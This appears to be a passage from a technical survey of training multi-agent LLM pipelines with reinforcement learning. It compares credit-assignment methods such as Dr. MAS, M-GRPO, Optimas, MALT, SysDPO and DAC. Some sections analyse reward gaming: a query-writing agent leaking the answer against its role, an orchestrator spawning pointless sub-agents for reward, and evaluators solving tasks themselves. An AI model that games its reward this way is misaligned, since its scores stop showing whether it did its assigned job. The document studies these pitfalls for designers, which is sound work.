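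In this example, using the team's mean doesn't change the expected direction of the helper's update, because the leader decides to call the helper before the helper writes anything. But it makes the update noisier. The average squared advantage of agent k's outputs under the team's statistics is

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

For the helper, this is 1.4, compared with 1 under its own statistics. If the leader had succeeded alone 16 times and the helper's four rollouts were unchanged, it would be 4.3. Values this large can make the gradient jump when one agent acts mainly in unusual or difficult cases.

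The leader's advantages are the same under both methods because it took part in all eight rollouts. Its decisions to call the helper have an average advantage of −0.77, so it learns to call the helper less often. That may be right for now, but it gives the helper fewer chances to improve.

Normalizing by agent requires no extra model calls. mmGRPO uses similar but smaller groups because it separates a stage's first call from its second, whereas *Dr. MAS* combines everything an agent does across the group.

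### Leaders with a varying number of helpers

A main agent may call a sub-agent once in one rollout and five times in the next. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) addresses this variation when training teams for research tasks, where each subtask the main agent hands out starts a separate sub-agent run. Its method, M-GRPO, computes advantages for the main agent and the sub-agents using the same logic.

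Rollouts can contain different numbers of sub-agent runs. For K rollouts, M-GRPO chooses a number d, roughly the most runs expected in any rollout, and fills a batch of K × d places, d for each rollout. The sub-agent's objective adds up the contributions of all its runs. Suppose four rollouts contain 1, 3, 2 and 2 runs. With d = 3, the batch has 12 places for eight runs, so the algorithm fills the other four with duplicates, and the only run in the first rollout counts three times. With d = 2, that run counts twice, and the algorithm drops one of the three runs in the second rollout.

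This keeps the batches at a constant size, which makes training on many processors easier. But a subtask's weight depends on how many others the leader assigned. A rollout in which the leader divided the work badly and made only one vague request could therefore have a large effect on the sub-agent.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) also trains the main agent and its sub-agents together, rewarding the team only for a correct final answer. It uses written grading criteria to assign credit.

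### Training only the leader

In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by contrast, Moonshot uses reinforcement learning to train only the orchestrator, which divides up a task and starts sub-agents to work on the parts in parallel. The sub-agents are copies of earlier checkpoints of Moonshot's open model, Kimi K2.5, and their weights stay frozen.

The technical report gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents, which are that training them alongside the orchestrator makes credit assignment ambiguous and training unstable. When the sub-agents are frozen, the algorithm can treat their replies as part of the environment, like search results. It only has to assign credit to the orchestrator's decisions, and the orchestrator no longer has to adapt to sub-agents that are also learning. Freezing also saves computation, because training can start with small sub-agents and switch to larger ones later.

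The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

r_perf scores the final result. r_parallel rewards starting sub-agents, and is there to prevent what the report calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. The leader in the eight rollouts above was heading that way, because calling an unreliable helper lowered its reward. But an orchestrator could collect r_parallel by starting many sub-agents with pointless jobs. r_finish therefore rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Both λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so that only the final result counts at the end.

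Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which measures how long a run takes when some of the work happens in parallel:

critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t )

For each stage t, this measure adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start two sub-agents and one to write the answer. If the sub-agents need 40 and 10 steps, the total is 42. Splitting the same work into two jobs of 25 steps reduces the total to 27. Starting a third sub-agent on an unnecessary five-step job leaves the total at 27, so it brings no benefit.

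The training tasks include searches across many sources and long documents that one agent could hardly finish within its limits. The prompts do not tell the model to work in parallel. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose gradually.

On broad searches, the agent swarm achieved an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and ran up to 4.5 times faster. F1 combines the share of required items a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct. According to Kimi's announcement, the swarm can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls the swarm the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but treats its scale as a company claim. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but according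 to Zhang, their public documentation doesn't disclose whether the coordination is trained with reinforcement learning.

The comparison with a single agent supports the swarm as a whole but doesn't test whether freezing the sub-agents works better than training them. The Plan-Path experiment favours joint training, but it used a model with 1.7 billion parameters that solved only 5% of the problems alone. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, and its sub-agents start with much stronger skills. Freezing probably does less harm when the sub-agents can already do their jobs.

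It also limits role drift among the helpers, because their behaviour can change only through the instructions and information they receive. The orchestrator can still drift from its role. In serial collapse, for example, it stops delegating, which counts as role drift if the final score holds up.

Separating the leader's role from the helpers' is harder when they work on the same files. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes preliminary experiments with a team in which a lead agent creates teammates that persist across tasks. Each teammate starts with either a copy of the lead's history or none of it. The agents message each other, share a task list, and edit one copy of the code, so they see each other's changes immediately. A failed test could result from one agent's edit, another's misleading message, or the lead's division of the work. A shared reward would remove the need to identify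 the cause, but it would penalize all the agents involved equally.

### Choosing agents, weights and groups

Before training, a developer can test each agent separately on subtasks with good instructions and inputs. If the helpers usually succeed, the problem lies in delegation or in combining their results, and training only the leader takes less compute and is more stable. It is also the only option if the helpers run on a commercial model with closed weights. If the leader assigns sensible tasks and the helpers fail them, the helpers need training. Joint training is most useful when the agents have to develop a way of working together, as in Plan-Path, or when none of them is good enough for the others to learn from.

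Sharing one set of weights is a sensible starting point if the roles require similar skills or training data is scarce. Separate adapters are worth the overhead when the roles produce very different outputs, such as programs and tests, and each role acts often enough to generate enough training data for its own adapter.

The comparison groups depend on how the agents interact and when the scores arrive:

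| Team | Comparison group |
|---|---|
| All agents act once, from fixed prompts | Joint attempts at the same task, as in MAGRPO |
| Several turns, with a useful score at each | Outputs from the same agent and prompt, as in AT-GRPO |
| Several turns, with a score only at the end | Rollouts of the same task, with each agent's own mean and deviation, as in *Dr. MAS* |
| A leader and a varying number of helper runs | Separate groups for leader and helpers, with batches of a fixed size if the software requires them, as in M-GRPO |

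An agent's own mean reward is unreliable if it acts in only two or three rollouts of a group, so a team with such an agent needs more rollouts per task. During training, developers should track how often each agent acts, its average reward and the size of its gradient, because a leader that stops calling a weak helper may raise the team's score while leaving the helper too little training data to improve.

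## Giving each stage its own learning signal

With a shared reward, the algorithm penalizes a good query whenever the answerer makes a mistake. Normalizing rewards for each agent, as *Dr. MAS* does, makes the updates less noisy, but the query's reward still depends on that one answer. A more direct approach is to estimate how much each output helps.

Just before the second search in the running example, we can keep the question and the first paragraph fixed, sample two candidate queries, and run the rest of the program five times from each. Suppose "Andrew Wood earlier band" leads to a correct answer in four runs, and "Andrew Wood Seattle singer" in two. Their estimated values are 4/5 = 0.8 and 2/5 = 0.4, so the first query is better, even though one of its runs failed.

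The estimate is noisy. If the true success rates are 0.8 and 0.4, five runs per query will rank the two queries in the wrong order about 4% of the time and tie them about 10% of the time. With one run per query, these figures are 8% and 44%. Judging the two queries also took ten partial runs, which is too much computation to repeat for every output during training.

### Optimas

*OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by training a model to predict the comparisons. Each stage k gets a local reward function r_k(x_k, y_k), which maps the stage's input and output to a number. The functions share one language model, Llama 3 8B with a LoRA adapter, but each has its own small output layer. Scoring a new query then takes one pass through this model instead of several runs of the program.

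A local reward is useful only if raising it also raises the final score R. Wu and colleagues call this local–global alignment. For any two outputs y⁺ and y⁻ that a stage could produce from the same input, it requires that

if r_k(x_k, y⁺) ≥ r_k(x_k, y⁻), then E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻]

The expectation averages over the random behaviour of the later stages. To collect training data for a stage, Optimas repeats four steps:

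1. Run the program up to that stage and record everything so far.
2. Sample two different outputs from the stage.
3. Run the later stages from each output and average the final scores.
4. Label the output with the higher average y⁺ and the other y⁻.

It then trains the local reward to minimize a pairwise ranking loss:

L = −log σ( r_k(x_k, y⁺) − r_k(x_k, y⁻) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Suppose the untrained reward function gives the better query 0.2 and the worse one 0.5, so the difference is −0.3 and the loss is 0.85. If training changes the rewards to 1.5 and 0.3, the loss falls to 0.26. The loss uses only which output is better, not by how much, but over many noisy comparisons, an output with a larger lead in expected final score wins more often. Wu and colleagues prove that if the chance of winning is a logistic function of that lead, the best possible local reward is the expected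 final score multiplied by a constant.

Optimas then improves one randomly chosen stage at a time. It optimizes a prompt by generating a few candidates and picking the one with the highest average local reward, and it trains model weights with PPO. It can also choose which model to call or how many passages to retrieve, which the other optimizers in this report leave to the developer. It keeps a change only if the final score improves on a small validation set.

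Each accepted change can make the local rewards inaccurate. If the answerer learns to require support from two passages, a query that used to lead to a lucky guess may no longer lead to a correct answer. A new style of query also gives the answerer passages unlike those its local reward was trained on. Optimas therefore collects a small batch of new comparisons after each change and trains the local rewards further on these and stored earlier ones. It also limits the size of each update, because a local reward is most reliable for outputs like those it has already learned from.

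Optimas changes one stage at a time and, under some regularity conditions, converges to a program that no change to a single stage can improve. Changing several stages together might still improve it. The two coding agents in the previous section that settled on strings would already be at such a point, because their score would rise only if both switched to lists at once.

### Optimas's systems and results

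Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five programs with different kinds of settings. They compared it with baselines including TextGrad and MIPRO, using similar numbers of program runs (about 700 to 800 on average).

| Task and metric | Settings tuned by Optimas | Unoptimized | TextGrad | MIPRO | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: a shopper's next item, accuracy | Weights of two small models, one prompt | 21.21 | 20.88 | 18.18 | 24.24 |
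| PubMedQA: medical questions, accuracy | Two choices of model, two prompts | 57.46 | 56.96 | 60.26 | 69.13 |
| STaRK-Prime: biomedical search, mean reciprocal rank | Two prompts, two numerical weights | 40.73 | 41.31 | 41.40 | 50.54 |
| HotpotQA: F1 | Four prompts, number of passages | 33.80 | 24.86 | 44.90 | 50.48 |
| BigCodeBench: programming, pass rate | Three prompts | 36.67 | 35.71 | 33.81 | 38.92 |

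Optimas was the only method to improve all five programs. The paper reports an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but for two of the programs, the gain isn't measured against the best competing score. On Amazon, that score was 21.89, from a reinforcement learning baseline. On BigCodeBench, it came from the unoptimized program, which did better than either prompt optimizer. Using those scores lowers the average gain to 10.6%.

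The table also doesn't isolate the benefit of local rewards. Wu and colleagues turned off MIPRO's demonstrations, so it could tune only instructions. Those demonstrations had contributed most of its gain on HotpotQA in the GEPA experiments. On PubMedQA, a method that only chose which models to call scored 67.93, so most of Optimas's improvement there probably came from its choice of models. BigCodeBench is the fairest comparison because Optimas tuned only prompts there. It beat the unoptimized program by 2.25 points, which is fewer than two of the 70 test tasks.

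There is better evidence that the local rewards predict the final score. On held-out pairs, they identified the output with the higher expected final score 78% of the time on average, from 65% on PubMedQA to 91% on BigCodeBench. GPT-4o, with 20 examples in its prompt, was right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Even a capable model apparently can't tell which intermediate output will lead to a better final score just by reading the outputs. In controlled tests on two stages, more accurate local rewards also led to higher final scores.

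The labels can be quite noisy. For the Amazon program, Wu and colleagues count two program runs per comparison, one from each candidate instead of the five in the example above. Fitting the local rewards took about 220 runs and validation another 93.

### Passing success rates back up a tree

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates the value of intermediate outputs without training a reward function. In its three-stage program, a generator drafts a solution, a verifier criticizes it, and a refiner writes the final answer from the draft and the criticism.

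For each training question, MALT samples three drafts, three critiques of each draft and three refinements from each critique. This tree has 27 final answers and takes 39 model calls. A refinement's value is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A critique's value is the average of its three refinements, and a draft's value is the average of its three critiques. One draft might have these critiques:

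| Critique | Correct refinements | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | Good |
| Second | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | Bad |
| Third | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | Good |

The draft's value is 0.67. MALT labels anything above 0.5 as good, so the draft counts as good too. The verifier gets two training pairs from this part of the tree, because both the first and third critiques beat the second. The refiner gets four pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect refinement of the same critique.

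MALT first fine-tunes a separate adapter for each role on that role's good outputs. It then trains the verifier and refiner on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. DPO didn't improve the generator in the main experiment, perhaps because its base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had already received extensive preference training on producing answers.

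Three samples give only a rough label. A critique that leads to a correct answer 40% of the time has a 35% chance of being labeled good. The values also come from the untrained models. Once the refiner improves, a different critique might help it most, but MALT doesn't sample a new tree. Optimas, by contrast, updates its local rewards.

Motwani and colleagues compared MALT with an untrained team, using a majority vote over three runs for each. MALT scored 57.25% to the team's 53.50% on the MATH benchmark, 90.50% to 87.00% on GSM8K, and 81.50% to 79.00% on a test of common-sense questions. Without voting, the gain on MATH was only 0.5 points, accuracy on the common-sense questions didn't change, and GSM8K fell from 84.75% to 83.50%. Motwani and colleagues attribute these weaker results to occasional hallucinations that voting removes. With a weaker model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the team's accuracy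 on GSM8K without voting rose from 60.50% to 71.00% after training.

### Learning from preferences over whole runs

Sometimes people can't score an output but can say which of two they prefer. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends DPO to programs with several stages. Its method, SysDPO, factors the probability of a whole run into the product of the probabilities of its stages' outputs.

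For stage k in a run s, let dₖ(s) be the logarithm of its output's probability under the current weights, minus the same quantity under the reference model. If people prefer run s⁺ to run s⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( β Σₖ [ dₖ(s⁺) − dₖ(s⁻) ] )

where β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the reference model. This version, SysDPO-Direct, requires a record of every intermediate output. It makes every output in the preferred run more likely by the same rule, so a poor query that preceded a good answer still benefits. However, if both runs used the same query, its two terms cancel, and only the answerer learns from the pair.

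Most preference datasets contain only questions and final answers. For these, SysDPO-Sampling generates a few likely but distinct intermediate outputs y and uses them to approximate the probability of a final answer z:

p(z | x) ≈ Σ_y p(y | x) · p(z | x, y)

This version does separate useful intermediate outputs from less useful ones. Suppose the first stage is equally likely to write draft A or draft B, and the second stage produces the preferred answer with probability 0.08 after A and 0.02 after B. A accounts for 80% of the sum and gets 80% of the weight in the update, so the first stage learns to write drafts like A.

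Wang and colleagues tested SysDPO-Direct on a program in which a language model writes three captions and an image model draws a picture for each. The pictures should show a steady progression, such as a cat becoming angrier. The order was correct 32% of the time before training, 38% after training only the image model, 65% after training only the language model, and 73% after training both. Picking the best of four attempts by the untrained system raised the figure to 67%, so sampling more gives much of the same improvement.

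One test of SysDPO-Sampling used two small Qwen models, the first to draft an answer and the second to improve it. A GPT-4 judge compared the pipeline's answers with the dataset's preferred answers on 193 questions. The untrained pipeline won 12.8% of the comparisons, the pipeline with separately trained models won 16.6%, and the jointly trained pipeline won 19.8%. With only the second model trained, the pipeline won 18.1%, about three questions fewer than with joint training.

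### Removing one agent's contribution

Another way to assign credit is to ask how the team would have done without a particular output. Counterfactual credit replaces agent i's output yᵢ with a default c, such as an empty message, and runs the later stages again:

Dᵢ = E[R | yᵢ] − E[R | c]

Suppose the answerer answers the Malfunkshun question correctly 30% of the time without passages. A query that raises this rate to 80% has a credit of +0.5. The query "Apple release date" retrieves nothing relevant and leaves the rate at 30%, so its credit is 0. A misleading passage that lowers the rate to 10% gives its query a credit of −0.2.

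The second term is the same for two queries written from the same input, so counterfactual credit ranks them in the same order as the estimate Optimas uses. The advantage of counterfactual credit is that comparing it with zero shows whether the stage is helping at all.

The main difficulty is that contributions overlap. If two searches find the same paragraph, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit even though the program needs one of them. Motwani and colleagues removed whole agents from MALT, and their GSM8K results illustrate the problem:

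| Agents | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Generator | 84.75 |
| Generator and refiner | 84.75 |
| Generator and verifier | 88.75 |
| All three | 90.50 |

Removing the verifier from the full team lowered the score by 5.75 points and removing the refiner lowered it by 1.75, a total of 7.5, but together they had added only 5.75 points to the generator's score. The refiner helped only when it had a critique to work from, so its credit depends on whether the verifier is present. The choice of default message also matters, because an agent that has never received an empty message may fail for that reason alone.

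### Separate rewards for a searcher and an answerer

The methods described so far derive each stage's signal from the final result. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) also checks the intermediate evidence. Its method, DAC (Divide and Cooperate), trains a searcher and an answerer, called the generator in the paper. During training, the answerer can abstain if the retrieved passages are insufficient.

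Let s be 1 if the passages are sufficient, a be 1 if the answer is correct, and v be 1 if the answerer abstains. The rewards are

searcher: s(1 − v)

answerer: s·a + (1 − s)·v

| Passages sufficient? | Answerer's output | Searcher's reward | Answerer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| No | Any answer | 0 | 0 |
| No | Abstains | 0 | 1 |

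If the searches find both paragraphs and the answerer writes "Pearl Jam", only the answerer loses its reward. If the searches fail, the answerer can still earn a reward by abstaining. The reward in the third row encourages the searcher to find evidence that the current answerer can use.

The searcher also gets a reward for each search, equal to the change in its score since the previous search. If the answerer abstains after the first search and accepts the evidence after the second, the rewards are 0 and 1. This reward resembles counterfactual credit because it compares the evidence with and without the latest search, but it can't measure the effect of removing an earlier search while keeping the later ones.

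The answerer can learn to abstain too often, since answering earns a reward only if the answer is correct. DAC therefore trains the answerer with irrelevant passages added to some of the sufficient evidence, so that it learns to handle imperfect search results. Leaving this step out lowered average accuracy by 2.6 points.

With Qwen3 8B, DAC averaged 47.2% exact match on seven question-answering benchmarks, with abstention turned off for the test. Two simpler rewards for the searcher did slightly worse. Rewarding it for a correct final answer lowered the average by 1.6 points, and rewarding it only for sufficient evidence lowered it by 2.2. Much of the second drop came from Bamboogle, a benchmark of only 125 questions. Without it, the drops would be about 1.5 and 1.2 points. The training curves are more informative, and show that with the evidence-only reward, search improved quickly but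 the answerer barely got better at using what the searcher found.

Park and colleagues also compared a shared LoRA adapter of rank 64 with two dedicated adapters of rank 32, one for each role, so the total size was about the same. The dedicated adapters averaged 39.8% with Qwen2.5 7B and 46.6% with Qwen3 8B, compared with 38.5% and 45.2% for the shared one. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training but fell behind as the roles became more specialized. The two arrangements used different learning rates, so specialization may not explain the whole difference. Fully fine-tuning one shared model did better than either, with 42.3% and 47.2%.

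### Usefulness and role fidelity

A local reward fitted to the final score measures how useful an output is. It doesn't measure role fidelity, the degree to which the output matches the stage's assigned job. Suppose the query writer already knows the answer and writes it into its second query:

| Second query | Correct answers in five runs | Follows the role prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| "Andrew Wood Seattle singer" | 2 | Yes |
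| "Andrew Wood earlier band" | 4 | Yes |
| "Malfunkshun band" | 5 | No |

The third query breaks the role prompt's rule against answering the question. But it retrieves the right paragraph and passes the answer to the answerer, so Optimas would label it the best of the three. More data or a better reward model wouldn't help, because the more accurately a local reward predicts the final score, the more reliably it scores this query highest.

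The same can happen in MALT. A wrong draft counts as good if the refiner usually corrects it, and a critique that just gives the correct solution counts as good even if it never identifies the error. Motwani and colleagues observed that their trained verifier often found mistakes by redoing the calculation. That is a reasonable way to check a solution, but the training signal doesn't distinguish it from ignoring the draft and solving the problem again.

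Optimas gives a milder example from HotpotQA. The metric was F1, which penalizes extra words, and the local reward for the answerer came to favour short outputs. The optimized prompt then explicitly limited the length. Short answers suit the answerer's role, but the local reward would have favoured them even if the role had been to explain the evidence.

Whether this matters depends on why the designer split the task. If only the number of correct answers counts, "Malfunkshun band" is an excellent query. But suppose the query writer remembers the wrong band, such as Green River, where other members of Mother Love Bone had played. The search will then return passages about that band and may lead the answerer to repeat the mistake. The designer may have added the search step to avoid this kind of error.

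A reward can instead measure each role by its own standard, as the tester's local reward does in *Stronger-MAS*. DAC similarly rewards the answerer for abstaining when it lacks enough evidence, even though abstaining never produces a correct answer.

Such a standard has to be specific enough to check on a single output. For the query writer, a program could reject any query that contains the correct answer, unless the answer already appears in the question or an earlier passage. This check needs only the answer key and the trace. Checking whether the searches found the right evidence also requires something like HotpotQA's labels for supporting sentences or a reliable judge. The query rule doesn't need re-fitting when another stage changes, because it doesn't depend on how the answerer uses the query.

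The check must be hard to pass without sufficient evidence. In DAC's experiments, the evidence counted as sufficient if a retrieved document contained the correct answer or if the answerer's own answer was correct. An answerer that remembered "Malfunkshun" after two useless searches would therefore earn a reward for both agents, although DAC's formulas are meant to give them nothing in that case. A document can also match the answer by accident. If the question is whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country, the answer is "no", and almost any passage contains those two letters. Park and colleagues acknowledge that incidental matches can pass, and suggest a check that considers meaning. Even a perfect check of the evidence would accept the passages that the query "Malfunkshun band" retrieves, so a designer who wants to prevent such queries has to grade the query as well.

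## Checking that joint training beats training one model

The methods so far all train several stages together. A developer could instead train one model to do the whole task, which avoids assigning credit among stages. A rising score during joint training doesn't show which option is better, because reinforcement learning on the same questions would probably have improved the single model too. A program with several stages also makes several model calls, which can raise accuracy even if the stages haven't learned to work together.

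In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that joint training nearly always improved on the untrained program, but that a model trained alone often did as well or better in the same program.

### The experiment

They trained three programs, which they call workflows:

- In the generator-evaluator loop, a generator writes a solution, and an evaluator accepts it or returns it with criticism. The generator gets up to three attempts at a math problem and two at a programming problem.
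- In voting, three generators (the voters) answer independently, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- In the orchestrator workflow, an orchestrator writes a plan, up to three workers attempt the problem, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on math and programming problems, with either a shared policy or separate policies. They trained each of the 36 settings with a single random seed. With separate policies, each type of role had its own LoRA adapter, so the three voters still shared one. Every role received the same reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO compared eight rollouts per problem and computed advantages for each role, as in *Dr. MAS*.

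They also trained a single model to solve each problem in one response, with the same algorithm, data and planned number of training steps. They used this model for two comparisons. In the first, it solves the problem in one response. In the second, it fills every role in the workflow, with each role's prompt but no training in the roles. In the running example, a developer would train one model to answer the questions, then give it the query writer's prompt for two calls and the answerer's prompt for the third.

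If a jointly trained team beats the single response but not the same-structure comparator, the workflow is useful but joint training has added nothing.

### The results

On math, the 1.7B model trained alone reached 49.9% accuracy with one response. The table gives each workflow's accuracy in per cent.

| Workflow | Trained together, shared policy | Trained together, separate policies | Model trained alone, in every role |
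|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 50.5 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Voting | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 52.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 |

The untrained workflows scored roughly 27% to 34%, so training helped a great deal. With separate policies, all three workflows also beat the single response, although the one-point lead for voting is within the noise. The last column shows that the model trained alone did better as orchestrator, worker and synthesizer than the three adapters that had trained together for those roles. Only the generator-evaluator loop clearly beat the same workflow run with the model trained alone.

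The other settings show much the same pattern. This table gives the lead of separate policies over the same-structure comparator, in percentage points.

| Workflow | Math, 0.6B | Math, 1.7B | Math, 4B | Code, 0.6B | Code, 1.7B | Code, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | +6.7 | +9.1 | +3.3 | +4.0 | +3.1 | −9.0 |
| Voting | −3.6 | +0.7 | −2.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| Orchestrator and workers | −1.6 | −3.0 | −8.1 | +1.6 | +0.1 | −6.4 |

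The loop's five positive results are the only statistically significant leads in the table. It lost on code with the 4B model partly because a run ended early. Among the 18 settings with a shared policy, the loop also had the only significant lead, 1.9 points on code with the smallest model.

### What each role learned

The evaluator mostly learned to check whether an attempt was finished. Each response to a math problem could use at most 5,120 tokens, and the generator often reached this limit before giving an answer. By the end of training, the 4B evaluator sent back every wrong first attempt that had hit the limit. But it sent back only 1 of the 11 wrong attempts that were complete, whereas the untrained evaluator had sent back 464 of 692.

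The generator adapted to an evaluator that would let it continue, in effect learning to use later turns as extra writing space. Near its best checkpoint, the 4B generator finished only 40% of its first attempts, but 98% of the finished ones were correct, compared with about 83% for the model trained alone. It then solved 60% of the unfinished problems in later turns. First-attempt accuracy fell from 47% before training to 40%, but the loop's final accuracy rose from 48% to 75%.

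The model trained alone had never been trained to do this. When the 1.7B version filled both roles in the loop, it scored 48.4%, slightly less than with a single response. Zeng and colleagues then replaced its evaluator with a fixed rule that continues an attempt only if it was cut off, and accuracy rose to 55.9%. With this more sensible retry rule for the single model, the jointly trained loop's lead at this size falls from 9.1 points to 1.7.

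With the jointly trained generator, the same rule worked about as well as the trained evaluator at the two larger sizes, scoring 60.4% against 57.6% at 1.7B and 74.9% against 75.2% at 4B. The trained evaluator was clearly better only at 0.6B, where it scored 39.5% and the rule scored 34.3%. But at that size the evaluator was often solving the problem itself as well as judging the solution. In 344 of the 408 problems that the 0.6B loop solved after a failed first attempt, the evaluator stated the correct answer before the generator did.

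Allowing the model trained alone a longer response also removes most of the loop's lead at the larger sizes. With a limit of 10,240 tokens, the 1.7B model trained alone scored 57.4% using about 4,000 tokens per problem, while the loop scored 57.6% using about 7,500. At 4B, the scores were 74.6% and 75.2%, and the loop again used about twice as many tokens. Only the 0.6B loop kept a substantial lead, 39.5% to 33.8%, and it used more than three times as many tokens.

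In voting, the aggregator learned to approximate a majority vote. When the 1.7B voters split two to one, it followed the majority 89% of the time, up from 73% before training. It scored within half a point of an actual vote count at the two smaller sizes and 3.1 points higher at 4B. Counting votes takes a few lines of code, so training an extra role to do it brought only a modest benefit. A majority vote over three responses from the model trained alone scored 57.8% at 1.7B, 6.9 points more than the jointly trained workflow, and also scored higher at the other two sizes.

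The voters had a poor learning signal. If two voters are right and the third is wrong, the final answer is usually right, and all three receive the reward. On math, about a quarter of the voter outputs that earned a reward were wrong. When Zeng and colleagues scored each 1.7B voter on its own answer instead, the workflow's best accuracy rose from 50.9% to 56.0%. This is good evidence for using the local rewards described in the previous section, although it comes from one run.

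The synthesizer learned both to select among the workers' answers and to solve problems itself. In the last 4B checkpoint with separate policies, 41% of its outputs gave little more than an answer, almost always the workers' most common one. On 16% of all problems, it answered correctly when no worker had. By then, 62% of the workers' outputs hit the token limit, so the synthesizer had to supply more of the solution.

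Joint training probably helped the loop most because its roles respond to each other over several turns. Continuing is useful only if the generator can make progress, and the generator benefits from stopping early only if the evaluator will let it continue. Voting requires less coordination because the voters work separately and the aggregator acts once. The Plan-Path experiment in *Stronger-MAS* fits this explanation, since its planner and tool user also gained far more from training together than from training alone.

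### Short outputs in a shared gradient

A shared policy peaked lower than separate policies in most settings and learned more slowly in nearly all of them. On math, one cause was how the loss counted tokens. Zeng and colleagues averaged the loss over the tokens in each output, then averaged over outputs. Each output has the same total weight, so a token's weight is

1 / (number of tokens in its output)

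Each token in a 200-token verdict has a weight of 1/200, and each token in a 4,000-token solution has a weight of 1/4,000, so a verdict token has 20 times the weight of a solution token.

Even with equal totals, the gradients can differ in size, because the gradients of individual tokens partly cancel when the algorithm averages them. If the token gradients were independent and similar in size, the average over n tokens would shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The verdict's gradient would then be √20, or about 4.5, times as large as the solution's. If both roles use the same weights, the role with the shorter outputs mostly determines the update.

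Zeng and colleagues measured this effect in the 1.7B voting workflow. The aggregator's outputs averaged 163 tokens, while the voters' averaged 2,241. The aggregator made one of the four calls, so an equal split would have given it 25% of the gradient, but its share was 76% to 90%. With the 4B model, its share was 91% to 96%. On code, where the two roles wrote outputs of similar length, the aggregator's share was 15% to 33%.

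The warning sign is that the solving role learns slowly even though the shared weights are changing quickly. A developer can't detect the problem from the total size of the gradient and has to measure each role's gradient separately. Output lengths can give an early indication. mmGRPO also averages over each output's tokens when it groups calls by stage, so a program with short queries and long answers could have the same problem if its stages share weights.

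To fix this, Zeng and colleagues multiplied each role's loss by its average output length, with the weights rescaled to average 1. This restores equal weight per token for the verdict and the solution. They measured learning speed as the number of steps a run took to make 90% of the improvement that both arrangements eventually reached. The original shared policy took 281 steps, the reweighted one 136, and separate policies 109. The reweighted policy peaked at 49.2%, close to the 50.9% for separate policies, but then fell 14.5 points. Giving the voters a larger share of the gradient made them learn faster but also exposed them to another fault.

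### Parallel roles that decline after their peak

With separate policies, accuracy on math often fell after reaching its best value:

| Workflow and model | Peak accuracy (training step) | Later accuracy (training step) |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, 1.7B | 50.9% (190) | 40.7% (300) |
| Voting, 4B | 68.1% (100) | 54.9% (215) |
| Orchestrator and workers, 4B | 67.9% (100) | 60.0% (180) |

The 1.7B orchestrator workflow fell by 4.5 points, mostly after step 300. These workflows all have a parallel role, meaning several agents do the same job with the same adapter. The 1.7B generator-evaluator loop has no parallel role but also declined late in training, so this fault does not explain every decline. Zeng and colleagues found no reliable decline at 0.6B or on code.

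In the declining runs with parallel roles, the lost accuracy came from the voters and workers. Their entropy rose, meaning that their choice of next token became less predictable. In the 1.7B voting run, the voters' entropy was about three times its early value when accuracy peaked and 12 times its early value by step 290, while the aggregator's fell slightly. The share of voter outputs that hit the token limit grew from 22% at step 130 to 47% at step 300. Accuracy on the training problems also fell, so the model was not overfitting. This decline differs from role drift, in which the final score does not fall.

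The decline is linked to the number of weight updates. In each training step, the program ran eight times on each of 64 problems, so the aggregator produced 512 outputs and the three voters produced 1,536 in total. The software made one update for every 512 outputs, so each step updated the voters' adapter three times and the aggregator's once. In most of the declining runs, successive updates to the parallel role's adapter also pointed in a similar direction more often than random noise would explain.

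Four variations on the 1.7B voting run help to isolate the cause:

| Change | Peak accuracy (training step) | Change by the end of the run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% (190) | −10.2 |
| Score each voter on its own answer | 56.0% (190) | −8.3 |
| Remove the aggregator and train one role alone | 50.2% (170) | −7.4 |
| Share weights and reweight by output length | 49.2% (190) | −14.5 |
| Make one voter update per training step | 60.9% (470) | −2.0 |

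The first two changes did not stop the decline, so neither the shared reward nor the workflow is necessary for it. Combining all the voters' outputs into one update preserved the learning speed and removed most of the decline. The final two-point drop was not statistically significant. Zeng and colleagues describe the fix as delaying the decline, since a longer run might still show one. The released code for *Dr. MAS* already makes one update per training step on math problems, while the code for AT-GRPO makes more updates for a policy with more outputs.

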